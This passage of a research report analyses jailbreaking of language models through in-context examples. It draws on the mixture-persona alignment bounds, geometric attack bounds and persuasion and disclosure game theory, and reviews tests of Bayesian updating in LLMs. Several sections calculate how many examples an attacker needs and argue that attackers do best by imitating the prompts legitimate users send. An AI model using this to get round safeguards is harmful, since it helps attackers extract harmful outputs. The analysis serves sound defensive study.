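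*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* does give a number. Its framework, called behaviour expectation bounds, scores every sentence from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good on some type of behaviour, and rates a model by the average score of its next sentence. The ill-behaved component has an initial weight of α in the model. After any prompt, its own average score is no higher than some negative number γ. Each further sentence drawn from it provides, on average, more than β in log odds against the well-behaved component. Given all this, there is a prompt of

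(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The first logarithm is roughly the distance from the prior to even odds, and dividing it by β gives the crossover point. The other two terms are the price of coming within ε of the bad component's own conduct. With α at 2 per cent, β at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, the guarantee takes 16 sentences, twice as many as the crossover point.

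The proof builds the prompt by sampling from the ill-behaved component, and a companion theorem shows that most samples work if they are long enough. An attacker with a source of typical bad text would therefore not need to select examples, except perhaps to shorten the prompt. Other theorems cover simple protections. If the developer places well-behaved text at the start of the prompt, the prompt length guaranteed to be enough for the attack grows in proportion to that text. If the developer samples many replies and keeps the best-behaved one, this length grows only with the logarithm of the number of replies, so choosing among 100 would add about nine sentences at a β of 0.5. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good component, which the attacker has to outweigh.

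The number of examples an attacker needs depends on the prior only through its logarithm, so training that makes a bad persona ten times rarer adds fewer than five examples when each has a weight of 0.5. Such training may even help the attacker if it makes the persona more distinctive. In the paper's experiments with Meta's Llama 2 models, the estimated β was about five times higher in the post-trained chat model than in the model without post-training. It is only a conjecture in the paper that post-training lowers α and raises β together. In the running example, if post-training cut the prior from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent and raised the weight of an example from 0.5 to 2.5, the attacker would need four examples instead of eight.

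Any probability distribution can be split into a better and a worse component, so treating the model as a mixture requires only a weak assumption. The stronger assumption is that the two components remain distinguishable, by at least β per sentence, however long the prompt becomes. Nobody can extract the true components from a real model, so the experiments used a copy trained to show the unwanted behaviour as a stand-in for the worse component. The fitted curve put the crossover at about three sentences, and the model lost its good behaviour at around that length. The theorem covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't establish whether the model would return to its usual character later in a long reply.

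Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, use geometry to reach a related conclusion. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the prompt is about, and a query, which is how the request is framed. For a given concept the model has n possible replies, and its probabilities for them form a point in a space with n − 1 dimensions. The harmful zone contains every point at which the harmful replies have a total probability of at least some small p. Su and colleagues assume that post-training makes harmful replies less probable without removing them, and that an attacker can move the point a distance ε towards the harmful zone by changing the query. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

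1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a rises with the share of harmful replies among the possible ones, and γₛ measures how densely post-training packs models into the part of the safe zone that the attacker cannot reach. The probability is taken over the models that training might have produced.

Because of the square root, small movements have large effects when there are many possible replies. With 10,001 replies, a movement of 0.03 adds 3 to the argument of Φ, which would raise it from 0.5 to 0.999. But if post-training packs models into the safest region about 740 times more densely than an even spread would, the same bound falls to zero and guarantees the attacker nothing. Post-training aims for this kind of concentration, so the theorem is least informative about the models on which post-training has worked best. The theorem also takes the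 attacker's reach, ε, as given and doesn't relate it to a number of examples. Su and colleagues leave in-context examples to future work.

### Limits that remain when the model is naive

A prior of exactly zero on a persona protects even a naive model, because no examples can raise it. Similarly, Xie and colleagues found in their experiments that in-context learning failed on concepts absent from training, though they suggest that a model might handle a new concept by recombining familiar parts. The prior of an unwanted persona is hard to reduce to zero when the training text contains similar personas. Su and colleagues prove that a model which fits its training text well must, on average, come close to reproducing what that text contains on harmful subjects, unless those subjects are very rare in it. A tiny prior gives only limited protection. For example, a persona with a prior of one in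 a trillion would need 56 examples that each supply 0.5 nats of evidence.

Examples cannot help a model distinguish between two personas that would write them equally often. This hardly matters in Xie and colleagues' setting, because concepts that are difficult to tell apart also give similar answers, and they prove that the remaining error shrinks as examples get longer. It matters more when an attacker's examples and final question concern different things. Suppose a helpful cook and a poisoner write identical recipes and differ only when someone asks about poisons. Even a thousand recipes would then leave the relative odds of the two personas unchanged. To shift those odds, the attacker has to include text that one persona is at least slightly more likely to write than the other.

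A cap on the length of the prompt limits the total weight of the examples. If a prompt has room for n examples and none weighs more than w, the attacker can overcome a prior of at most nw in negative log odds. Zhu and colleagues treat this as teaching on a budget, where the teacher chooses the most effective examples within a fixed limit. A prompt with room for 10,000 examples at 0.5 each would allow 5,000 in log odds, far more than any plausible prior requires. The cap therefore matters mainly when later examples count for less than earlier ones. Suppose the prior is about 2 per cent and the first example weighs 0.5. If each later example has 90 per cent of the weight of the one before, the total stays below 5, and the posterior passes one half at the fifteenth example. If each has 80 per cent, the total stays below 2.5, and the posterior stays below 20 per cent however many examples the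 attacker adds.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) derives a different limit on short prompts by counting. With a vocabulary of T words, there are at most (T + 1)ᵐ prompts of up to m words. Because probabilities sum to one, each prompt can give at most eᵃ outputs a probability of e⁻ᵃ or more. There are Tᴸ possible outputs of L words, so if L is sufficiently greater than m, some outputs stay below that probability under every such prompt. An attacker who needs one exact text of 1,000 words may find that no prompt of 900 words reliably produces it. This limit gives developers little protection, because most attackers would be satisfied with any of the many replies that fit the target persona.

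### When the attacker does not know how examples will be read

So far the attacker has known the weight of every example. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) study a sender who doesn't. They ask whether a patient should prefer a doctor, to whom he can point out unusual facts about himself, or an algorithm that reads a longer but fixed list. The patient has n yes-or-no characteristics, and a function f maps the full list to his true condition. The doctor sees only the characteristics he shows her, up to a fixed share of the total. She then estimates his condition as the average of f over everyone who shares those characteristics, without adjusting for the fact that he chose them. Iakovlev and Liang point out that Bayes plausibility fails here, which seems to give the patient great power over her estimate.

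Their theorem shows that, under two assumptions, the expected gain from showing the best selection shrinks to zero as n grows. The first is that the patient has no idea which characteristics, or which values of them, count in his favour. The second is that a longer list does not make his condition more predictable overall, and only allows f to be more complicated.

In the proof, a longer list helps the patient by giving him more selections to choose from. But this is outweighed by a second effect: each selection also leaves more characteristics unseen, so the doctor's estimate is an average over more kinds of people, and such averages hardly differ from one another. In an example made for this report, a coin flip decides for each complete list whether the condition is +1 or −1, and the patient can show up to half of his characteristics. With two characteristics, he can raise the doctor's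 estimate by 0.31 on average. With 20, the average gain is at most 0.17, and with 40 it is below 0.01.

These figures, like the theorem, assume the patient gets the best selection in hindsight, so a poor choice made in ignorance does not explain the problem. If the meaning of each fact depends on all the others with no regular pattern, even the best-chosen half of the facts provides almost no information about the whole.

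The result fails when the sender knows whether a fact will raise or lower the estimate. In one of Iakovlev and Liang's counterexamples, every characteristic with a value of 1 is known to be good news. A patient whose values are all 1 can then raise the estimate from 0.25 to 0.375 by showing half of them, however many there are. In another, a patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 knows that this fact makes a thyroid condition more likely. The gain can also remain if so few characteristics are relevant that the patient can show all of them.

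Attackers who use in-context examples are usually in the same position as the patient from Chernobyl. They know that text in the target persona's style counts as evidence for that persona, and with that knowledge they can persuade the model despite the theorem. The theorem would protect a model better against text whose effect has no evident connection with its content. Even then, an attacker can try different examples and observe the replies, whereas the patient has only one consultation. Zhu and colleagues describe a teacher who knows only part of the learner's method and asks it test questions between lessons to find out the rest.

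Mild uncertainty about the weights barely hinders the attacker. If an example's weight could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5, an attacker facing a 2 per cent prior can send sixteen examples instead of eight and push the model's posterior above one half whatever the weight is. The larger number does not make a naive model discount the examples.

### Receivers that move only part of the way

Some receivers take the evidence at face value but give it too little influence. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study one whose final belief lies between the prior and the correct posterior:

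final belief = (1 − α) × prior + α × Bayesian posterior

Here α, which is unrelated to the α of the mixture theorem, is the fraction of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior that the receiver's belief moves. Their examples are people who discount advice from algorithms, such as merchants who receive fraud warnings from an online marketplace. In their model, the sender commits to a signal and the receiver knows it. The final belief reaches a threshold t above the prior only if the Bayesian posterior reaches prior + (t − prior)/α. If α is smaller than (t − prior)/(1 − prior), the required posterior exceeds 1 and persuasion is impossible.

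An original calculation for a naive model with a prior of 2 per cent and a threshold of 50 per cent shows that such a bias would increase the number of examples an attacker needs. If the model moves only 60 per cent of the way from its prior to the Bayesian posterior, the attacker has to raise that posterior to 82 per cent, which takes 11 examples instead of the 8 needed without the bias. If the model moves 50 per cent of the way, the attacker needs 16. Below 49 per cent, no number of examples is enough, because the model's final belief would stay under the threshold even if the Bayesian posterior reached 100 per cent.

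A model could also underreact on the scale of log odds, for example by giving every example half its proper weight. The attacker would again need 16 examples, but unlike the first kind of caution, this one sets no absolute limit, so enough examples could outweigh any prior above zero. We could not distinguish the two kinds from a single measurement at a small number of examples.

A sender who does not know α can learn it from the receiver's actions. Pan and colleagues' method starts with strong evidence and weakens it in small steps, because evidence that is stronger than necessary still produces the desired action and wastes only a little, while evidence that is too weak fails to produce it. Over T rounds, the method's total loss compared with a sender who knew α from the start grows only as log log T, and they prove that no method's loss can grow more slowly. Their receiver keeps the same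 bias throughout, as a language model with fixed weights might.

How far such results carry over depends on the form of the bias. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) builds on work by de Clippel and Zhang on receivers whose beliefs are a fixed distortion of the Bayesian posterior. The sender's best signal generally depends on the distortion, and no single assumption about updating gives the best strategy in every problem. A set of examples that an attacker has fitted to one model's way of updating may therefore not be the best set for another model.

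## Theory: how suspicion of selected evidence limits the attacker

A sender who can hide evidence but not forge it may have little power, because the receiver can draw conclusions from what is missing. Suppose used cars come in ten qualities, from 1 to 10, all equally common. Each seller can prove her car's quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller kept silent, buyers would pay 5.5, so the seller of a 10 would do better to show her proof. Once the sellers of 10s have done so, the average quality of the unproven cars drops to 5, and the seller of a 9 has even more reason to show hers. This continues until only the worst cars remain unproven.

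Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman and Milgrom both published the argument in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. More generally, *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains that concealment is unprofitable because a receiver who encounters it assumes the worst.

The argument holds only if the response changes with every small change in belief, as the price does here. If the price is instead fixed, and buyers purchase any car with an expected quality of at least 6, sellers can do better by disclosing less. If every seller of a car from 2 to 10 proves only that it is "at least a 2", the average quality of those cars is 6, so buyers purchase all of them and no seller has a reason to prove more. Nine cars in ten then sell, compared with five in ten under full disclosure, and even a sender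 with full commitment could not sell more. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies receivers with a finite list of actions, and identifies conditions under which a sender who can only disclose or withhold still does as well as one with full commitment. A language model that either complies or refuses also has a finite list of actions.

### When the receiver does not know how much evidence exists

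Unravelling also requires the receiver to know that the sender has evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not change the firm's later earnings. He argued that they can do so because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who has no forecast.

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) gives the example of a professor negotiating a salary. Half of all professors have no evidence of their worth, and their average value is 60. A quarter have good evidence and a value of 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and a value of 30. The dean wants to pay each professor his value. Professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence say nothing, and the dean pays every silent professor 50, the average value of the silent group.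 Concealment therefore raises the pay of professors with bad evidence by 20 and lowers the pay of those with no evidence by 10.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling also fails across a series of richer models in which the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that it has no more to show. For instance, a fund manager can leave out the early years of a poor trading record and pass for someone who started later.

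When the receiver can only say yes or no, suspicion can harm honest senders without helping dishonest ones. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) gives the example of aircraft makers seeking a regulator's approval. Half of all designs are good. Two thirds of the makers of bad designs have evidence of failures, which they can hide, and no other maker has any evidence. The regulator approves a design only if it is at least two thirds likely to be good. Designs whose makers have no evidence are good 75 per cent of the time, so the regulator would approve them if it could identify them. But if the makers with evidence of failures hide it, only 50 per cent of the designs submitted without evidence are good. In every equilibrium Jiang finds, the regulator rejects every design.

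### Imitation with large sets of data

*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) extends the problem to a sender who has a large data set and can delete any observations before disclosing it. This is closer to a prompt full of examples than a single piece of good or bad news is. In equilibrium, the sender deletes observations until the rest look like the complete data of someone in a better state. Gao's example is the seller of a rain-forecasting program. Of a good program's forecasts, 60 per cent are correct predictions of dry weather, against 40 per cent for a poor program. The seller of a poor program can delete failures until the proportions match those of a good one, but he has to start with one and a half times as much data as the set he is imitating.

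The receiver can therefore treat the size of the data set as evidence. In Gao's example, good and poor programs are equally common, and the receiver thinks middling amounts of data are the most likely. If a data set has the proportions of a good program but is no more than a third of the largest possible size, the receiver is only 31 per cent confident that the program is good. Confidence is 57 per cent at half the largest size. At two thirds or more it is 100 per cent, because no seller of a poor program could have that much data left after the deletions.

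Sellers of poor programs who have a lot of data gain by deleting some of it, at the expense of honest sellers of good programs who have little. Gao proves that a receiver who expects senders to have more data is more sceptical of any given submission, and that the outcome approaches full information as uncertainty about the amount of data disappears. The receiver can't detect deletions from the submission alone, because every submission looks like a complete data set from some state. To suspect deletion, the receiver needs some idea of how much data the sender should have.

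Zhu's work on machine teaching showed that the best examples for a naive receiver often exaggerate the target. Gao's senders avoid exaggeration because it would reveal that they had selected the evidence. An attacker who faces a suspicious model has the same reason to show different kinds of conduct in the same proportions as sincere users do.

### When selected evidence is more informative than random evidence

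A sophisticated receiver can benefit from letting the sender choose the evidence. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random sample with the highest results picked from a larger one. Which is better for the receiver depends on the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a value divided by the probability of getting that value or less. Selection always helps the receiver if a better state raises this rate by a larger proportion at higher values, and always harms the receiver if the proportion is smaller at higher values.

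Selection helps the receiver when each measurement is a true quantity plus normally distributed noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten measurements is on average 1.54 too high, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. A receiver who knows that the sender picked the highest of ten can subtract 1.54 and get a better estimate than one random measurement would give.

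With yes-or-no evidence, selection can instead reduce what the receiver learns. In the earlier example, writers with the target persona give type A replies 60 per cent of the time and other writers 15 per cent, so a type A reply chosen at random has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the sender instead looks through ten replies and shows a type A reply whenever there is one, nearly all writers with the persona can supply one, but so can 80 per cent of the others. The ratio falls to about 1.25. At even prior odds, a receiver identifies the writer correctly 72.5 per cent of the time from one random reply, but only 60 per cent of the time from the selected reply. (This example is original.) As the sender searches through more replies, the value of a type A reply as evidence approaches zero.

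In both cases the receiver has to know how many candidates the sender searched. If the measurement was the best of 100, the right correction is 2.51 standard deviations, and a receiver who assumes it was the best of ten and subtracts 1.54 is wrong by almost a full standard deviation.

### A sender with secret experiments

Dai and colleagues analyse the case where the receiver lacks this knowledge. Their motivating example is the drug industry, where companies register some trials in advance and can run others later without telling anyone. Even the legal duty to report results is weak in practice. Of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019, only about 41 per cent met the one-year deadline.

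In the model, the sender first runs a public experiment, and both sides see its design and result. The sender then learns privately how many more experiments it can run, a number called its capacity. It runs as many of these as it likes, one at a time, and chooses which results to disclose, but it cannot falsify them. The receiver sees the disclosed experiments but not how many others the sender ran.

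Dai and colleagues define the receiver's naive belief as the one it would hold if the results it was shown were all the results the sender had. The true posterior also allows for results that the sender may have hidden. The discount for suspicion is the difference between the two.

Their main example has a good state and a bad state, and a receiver with three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. The receiver takes action 0 if the good state is less than one third likely, action 3 if it is more than two thirds likely, and action 2 in between. Suppose the prior probability of the good state is one quarter. With full commitment, the sender's best experiment gives a "promising" report in every good state and in two thirds of bad ones. A promising report raises the receiver's belief in the good state to exactly one third, just enough for action 2. These reports occur three quarters of the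 time, so the sender's average payoff is 1.5, compared with 0.75 under full disclosure.

Suppose that half of all senders can secretly run one more experiment. After a promising report, such a sender can learn the state and publish the result only if it is good. If the receiver still responds to silence with action 2, this sender gets 3 in the good state and keeps its 2 in the bad one, for an average of 1.75. But silence is now evidence of the bad state, because the senders who publish nothing more after a promising report include all those in the bad state and only half of those in the good state. A receiver who ignored this selection would still put the probability of the good state at one third. The correct posterior is one fifth, so the receiver takes action 0. Dai and colleagues prove that no equilibrium here gives the sender its commitment payoff.

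The problem arises at what they call a non-credible belief, one at which the sender would gain by proving some state that the receiver still thinks possible. In the example, every belief strictly between zero and two thirds is non-credible, because proving the good state would raise the receiver's action to 3. At a belief of three quarters, the receiver already takes action 3, so the sender would gain nothing by proving the good state.

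When both sides' preferences are suitably ordered and the best experiment leads only to credible beliefs, the sender can secure its commitment payoff whatever the receiver believes about its capacity. If the best experiment leads to even one non-credible belief, some forms of uncertainty about capacity make that payoff impossible. The proof compares senders whose capacities differ by one experiment. The sender with the extra experiment can copy the other, then use the extra experiment to reveal the state and publish only a favourable result. Each additional experiment therefore raises the sender's payoff. If the commitment payoff were still achievable, these gains would be large enough that, with enough experiments, the payoff would exceed the highest one possible.

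The sender's payoff falls only because the receiver is unsure how many experiments the sender can run. If the receiver knows that the sender can run exactly five more, the sender can run five uninformative ones and publish them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing. If the receiver is almost sure of the number, some equilibrium still gives the sender nearly its full commitment payoff.

Uncertain capacity need not hurt the prosecutor in the example of the prosecutor and judge. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge with a belief of either zero or one half. The judge already convicts at one half, and no further evidence can help at zero, so both beliefs are credible. The same would hold for a sender facing a language model with one threshold for compliance. A model that gives partial help at moderate beliefs and full help at high ones is more like the receiver with three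 actions, and suspicion could reduce what a sender gains from it.

Dai and colleagues show that if the receiver thinks any number of extra experiments might exist, there is also an equilibrium in which it assumes the worst state not yet ruled out. The sender can then do no better than reveal everything at the start. In the judge example, the conviction rate would fall from 60 per cent to 30. The theory does not determine which of these equilibria would occur.

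### What capacity means for an attacker

Nobody appears to have applied the idea of capacity to prompts. The nearest equivalent is the number of candidate examples, or of whole prompts, that an attacker can look through before choosing what to send. This fits an attacker who has to use genuine material, such as past replies from a company's files. The number of files would then matter to how the model should interpret the examples, as it does for Gao's receiver.

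The models fit much worse when the attacker writes the examples. In all of these models, the evidence available to the sender depends on the state. A sender in the bad state cannot produce proof of the good one, so even the most suspicious receiver has to accept such proof. But a person with no legitimate need can write the same examples as a person with one, so searching for more examples reveals nothing about the state, and neither does the absence of bad ones.

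In Gao's model, a large submission is convincing because imitators who delete observations run short of data. An attacker who can write freely never runs short, so a long prompt proves very little. Unlike the sender in Dai and colleagues' model, the attacker also cannot prove that nothing is hidden, because no finite number of disclosed attempts would exhaust the possibilities.

The effect of a lack of commitment depends on whether the sender can only hide evidence or can also forge it. Frechette's (2017) slides on communication under different rules describe the two extremes. Without commitment, unravelling reveals everything if the receiver can verify messages, while messages convey nothing if the receiver cannot. Written examples are unverifiable, so they carry weight only because most people who write prompts are sincere. The attacker is therefore limited by the number of honest people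 who send a given prompt, rather than by the attacker's own stock of evidence.

### An illustration with a rare prompt

The following calculation is original and uses the same invented population as before, scaled up to a million users. The population consists of 100,000 attackers, 18,000 honest users with a legitimate need for some discouraged behaviour, and 882,000 other honest users. Suppose one in 1,000 of the honest users with such a need would send a certain prompt, but only one in a million of the other honest users would.

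This prompt has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which moves a naive model from a prior of 2 per cent to a posterior of about 95 per cent. An attacker who ranks prompts by likelihood ratio, the best method against a naive model, would choose this prompt or a similar one.

Suppose all 100,000 attackers use this prompt. The model then receives it from 18 legitimate users, about one other honest user, and 100,000 attackers. A sophisticated model that accounts for this assigns a probability of 18 in 100,019, or about 0.02 per cent, to a legitimate need, far below the 1.8 per cent prior for the population as a whole. Attackers have fewer honest users to hide among when a prompt is more distinctive of legitimate users. At a 50 per cent threshold, the prompt stops working once more than 17 attackers use it.

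Attackers could spread themselves over many rare prompts of the same kind, but at most 1,000 prompts can each come from one in 1,000 legitimate users, because the shares can't add up to more than one. Even if the attackers spread themselves equally over all 1,000, each prompt would come from 100 attackers and 18 legitimate users, giving a posterior of about 15 per cent.

A common prompt can hide more attackers. Suppose 20 per cent of legitimate users and one in 1,000 of the other honest users send a plainer prompt. That makes 3,600 legitimate users and 882 others, so the prompt's likelihood ratio is only 200 and a naive model's posterior is 80 per cent. But the plainer prompt works much better for attackers against a sophisticated model, because about 2,700 of them can use it before the posterior falls below one half.

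| What all 100,000 attackers send | Naive model's posterior | Sophisticated model's posterior |
|---|---|---|
| The rare prompt | 95% | 0.02% |
| The common prompt | 80% | 3.4% |
| The same mix of prompts as legitimate users | 80% for the common prompt, 95% for the rare one | about 15% for either |

If the model complies with a probability equal to its posterior, each attacker will want to switch to whichever prompt has the highest posterior. They stop switching when all the prompts they use have roughly the same posterior. Then about one attacker in 1,000 sends the rare prompt and about one in five sends the common one, the same proportions as among legitimate users. The attackers' best reply to suspicion is therefore to copy what legitimate users send. Copying them raises the attackers' success rate from 0.02 per cent to about 15 per cent, compared with 95 per cent against a naive model.

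Common prompts give attackers a larger advantage when attackers are few. With only 1,000 attackers among the same honest users, the posterior would be 1.8 per cent if all the attackers sent the rare prompt and 66 per cent if they all sent the common one. In the second case, a model with a 50 per cent threshold would help every attacker.

The discount depends on facts about the population that no single prompt contains. A naive model needs only the ratio between two frequencies, one in 1,000 and one in a million. A sophisticated model also needs the frequencies themselves, the share of users who are attackers, and some idea of which prompts attackers favour. If it used the correct share of attackers, a tenth, but wrongly assumed that they sent the same mix of prompts as legitimate users, it would calculate a posterior of 15 per cent after the rare prompt, when the true figure was 0.02 per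 cent.

### Rules fixed in advance

So far the receiver has judged each message as it arrived. A developer could instead fix a rule for responding to certain kinds of prompt and hold the model to it, which would make the receiver the one who commits.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can check only one of two facts that bear on a speaker's request. The listener announces a rule for which fact to check and whether to accept, depending on what the speaker says. Choosing the fact at random often helps, since a speaker who knew which one the listener would check could lie freely about the other.

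In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006), the speaker chooses which evidence to show, as an attacker does. In one example, the speaker wants to prove that his percentile ranks on two tests average above 50, but he can show only one result. If the listener accepts any result above the 50th percentile, she makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Because the speaker can pick his better result, the best rule accepts only results better than two thirds of the population, which reduces the error rate to one sixth.

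A rule can also restrict which combinations of evidence count. Suppose five independent facts each favour the speaker with probability one half, and the listener should accept if at least three do. The speaker can show only two. If the listener accepts any two favourable facts, the decision is wrong in 10 cases out of 32. Glazer and Rubinstein reduce this to 4 in 32 by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepting only a pair from the same group. A speaker with at least three favourable facts always has two in the same group. In 6 of the 10 cases with exactly two favourable facts, the facts are in different groups, so the listener correctly rejects.

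These rules do better than taking evidence at face value, but not necessarily better than case-by-case suspicion. When there are finitely many possibilities and the listener can only accept or reject, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the best rule is also an equilibrium without commitment, so a listener who reasons correctly about each message may reach the same result. This can fail when the listener has three actions. In one of their examples, the listener should promise to respond cautiously to a message that, under the promise, only one kind of speaker would send. Once the message arrives, she knows the state and would rather break the promise. She gets 0.6 on average with the promise and at most 0.2 without it.

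Hart and colleagues prove a stronger result for responses on a continuous scale, such as salaries. They assume that senders can hide evidence but not fake it, that all senders want the highest reward, and that senders tell the whole truth whenever hiding evidence would not raise their reward. Under these assumptions, the receiver gains nothing from commitment. In the professor example, this is because the dean could get professors with bad evidence to reveal it only by paying them more than professors with no evidence, even though they are worth less. That would be worse for the dean than paying both groups 50.

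The theorem assumes that nobody can fake evidence, so it does not cover most attacks, which use invented examples. If imitation takes no effort, commitment still has no benefit in the population above, because the best rule at a 50 per cent threshold is the blanket refusal described earlier.

Commitment does help if imitation takes resources. In the earlier case of 1,000 users, where those resources were worth a quarter as much to an attacker as success, the model without commitment helped 4.5 legitimate users and 4.5 attackers on average. If the developer instead fixes the compliance rate at 24 per cent, the resources are worth slightly more than the expected gain, so no attacker tries imitation and the model helps only legitimate users, 4.3 on average. A model that judged each prompt afresh could not keep to this rule. With no attackers among the senders, its best response would be to help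 all 18 legitimate users, and attackers would then start imitating them again.

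## Tests of whether language models update as Bayesians

Every limit on the attacker so far comes from Bayes' rule. The cap of 18 successful attackers in 100 holds only if the model's posteriors average out to its prior. Even the naive model, which has no such cap, adds up the weights of its examples according to Bayes' rule. If real language models update in some other way, neither theory describes them. Researchers can check this, because Bayes' rule constrains a model's predictions in ways that don't depend on its prior.

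### The martingale property

Suppose a Bayesian who considers every bias of a coin equally likely sees two heads and one tail, and so gives the next flip a 60 per cent probability of heads. The Bayesian then makes up that flip, choosing heads with 60 per cent probability, and treats it as real. An invented head raises the prediction to 67 per cent and an invented tail lowers it to 50. The invented flip contains no information about the coin, so it should not change the prediction on average, and it does not: 0.6 × 67 + 0.4 × 50 = 60.

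This is the martingale property. If Z₁ to Zₙ are the data so far, it requires that for every k

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ)

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned the martingale property into a test. In their example, a company testing a headache drug has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the rest. If the model has the property, its prediction for a missing patient should be the same, on average, whether it fills in that patient first or last. The patients' results are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Any Bayesian who treats data as exchangeable has the martingale property, but a model can have the property without being Bayesian.

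Bayes plausibility is similar to the martingale property in that both require the average future belief to equal the present one. But Bayes plausibility averages beliefs about the state over the messages a known signal would send, while the martingale property averages predictions over data the model generates itself. Attackers do not draw their examples from the model's own predictions, so a naive model can have the martingale property exactly and still comply with all 100 attackers. Passing the test would support the sum of weights, but not the cap on attackers.

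### Drift in the model's own predictions

Falck and colleagues used three kinds of synthetic data: coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short text records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease. They tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each model read a series, then extended it many times, and the researchers compared the results with those of a reference Bayesian model.

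After reading 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Models left that range more often when they generated 100. On the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property when it generated half as many numbers as it had read. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it on the patient records. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

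The long runs are the weaker part of this evidence. According to the paper, small lapses accumulate when a model's output becomes its input. With a 1 per cent chance of a lapse at each step, the chance of at least one is 22 per cent over 25 steps and 63 per cent over 100. An attacker's examples come from outside the model, so errors don't accumulate in this way when it reads 100 of them. A model may also fail the test because it doesn't treat the data as exchangeable. Order matters in most text, and a Bayesian who expected the coin to change would fail too.

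Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The coin-flip study found almost the reverse pattern, but its models had already read 50 flips, while these began with no data. Drift shrank when the prompt included a few answers that the model had given separately, and after fine-tuning that penalised drift. Reducing drift did not reliably make the model's confidence more accurate.

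In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) test a property closer to Bayes plausibility. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, to reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers. A separate model scored how strongly each text expressed a belief. If updates follow Bayes' rule, the starting belief should not predict their direction, so a regression of the change in belief on the starting belief should have a slope of zero. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups and averaged about 0.10 per step on contested opinions. At that slope, a model that starts at 80 per cent moves up by 6 points more, on average, than one that starts at 20 per cent. However, the experiment measures how models respond to their own reasoning, not to evidence that someone else supplies.

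### How much each piece of evidence counts

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion by giving models the evidence directly. All their models began with a bias towards heads. Telling a model in words how often the coin landed heads did little to correct this, especially without post-training, but showing it flips reduced the bias. The researchers then gave models 100 flips, with a 75 per cent chance of heads for the first 50 and a 25 per cent chance for the rest. The models' predictions broadly followed a Bayesian update but gave recent flips more weight. In the best-fitting formula, each new flip multiplies the weight of everything before it by a factor γ.

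For a Bayesian who believes the coin never changes, γ is 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, γ was 0.88, and for its post-trained version it was 0.47. At 0.88, even a very long series counts for no more than about eight flips at full weight, and at 0.47 for fewer than two. Some forgetting was reasonable in this experiment, because the coin changed halfway through.

Forgetting could help or hinder an attacker. In the running example, a naive model's posterior passes one half after eight examples. If a γ of 0.88 applied to the examples but not to the prior, the attacker would need 22. If it also applied to the prior, as in Gupta and colleagues' formula, six would be enough. This calculation is original, and nobody has shown that the forgetting seen with coin flips also occurs with personas. In a prompt full of similar examples, forgetting also produces the diminishing returns that Bigelow and colleagues allow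 for, because each new example partly replaces the old ones.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation. Small models' predictions often stayed too close to 50 per cent, while large models' often went too far towards 0 or 100, so larger models were not simply closer to Bayes' rule. In the running example, a model whose log-odds moved one and a half times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes would need six examples instead of eight. Putting the same flips in a single prompt could visibly change the predictions, mainly in the smaller models. When judging personal conflicts, models that replied to the user along the way favoured the user more than models that only read the same evidence.

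These coin-flip methods need a model's exact probabilities. Gupta and colleagues note that these are unavailable for closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, so most of the detailed evidence concerns small open models. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes a test on the log-odds scale, which correlates the weight that a model's own probabilities assign to a piece of evidence with the change in log odds that follows. A high correlation would support treating updates as a sum of weights, but it would not reveal a constant error of scale, because a model that gave every example half its proper weight would still have a correlation of 1.

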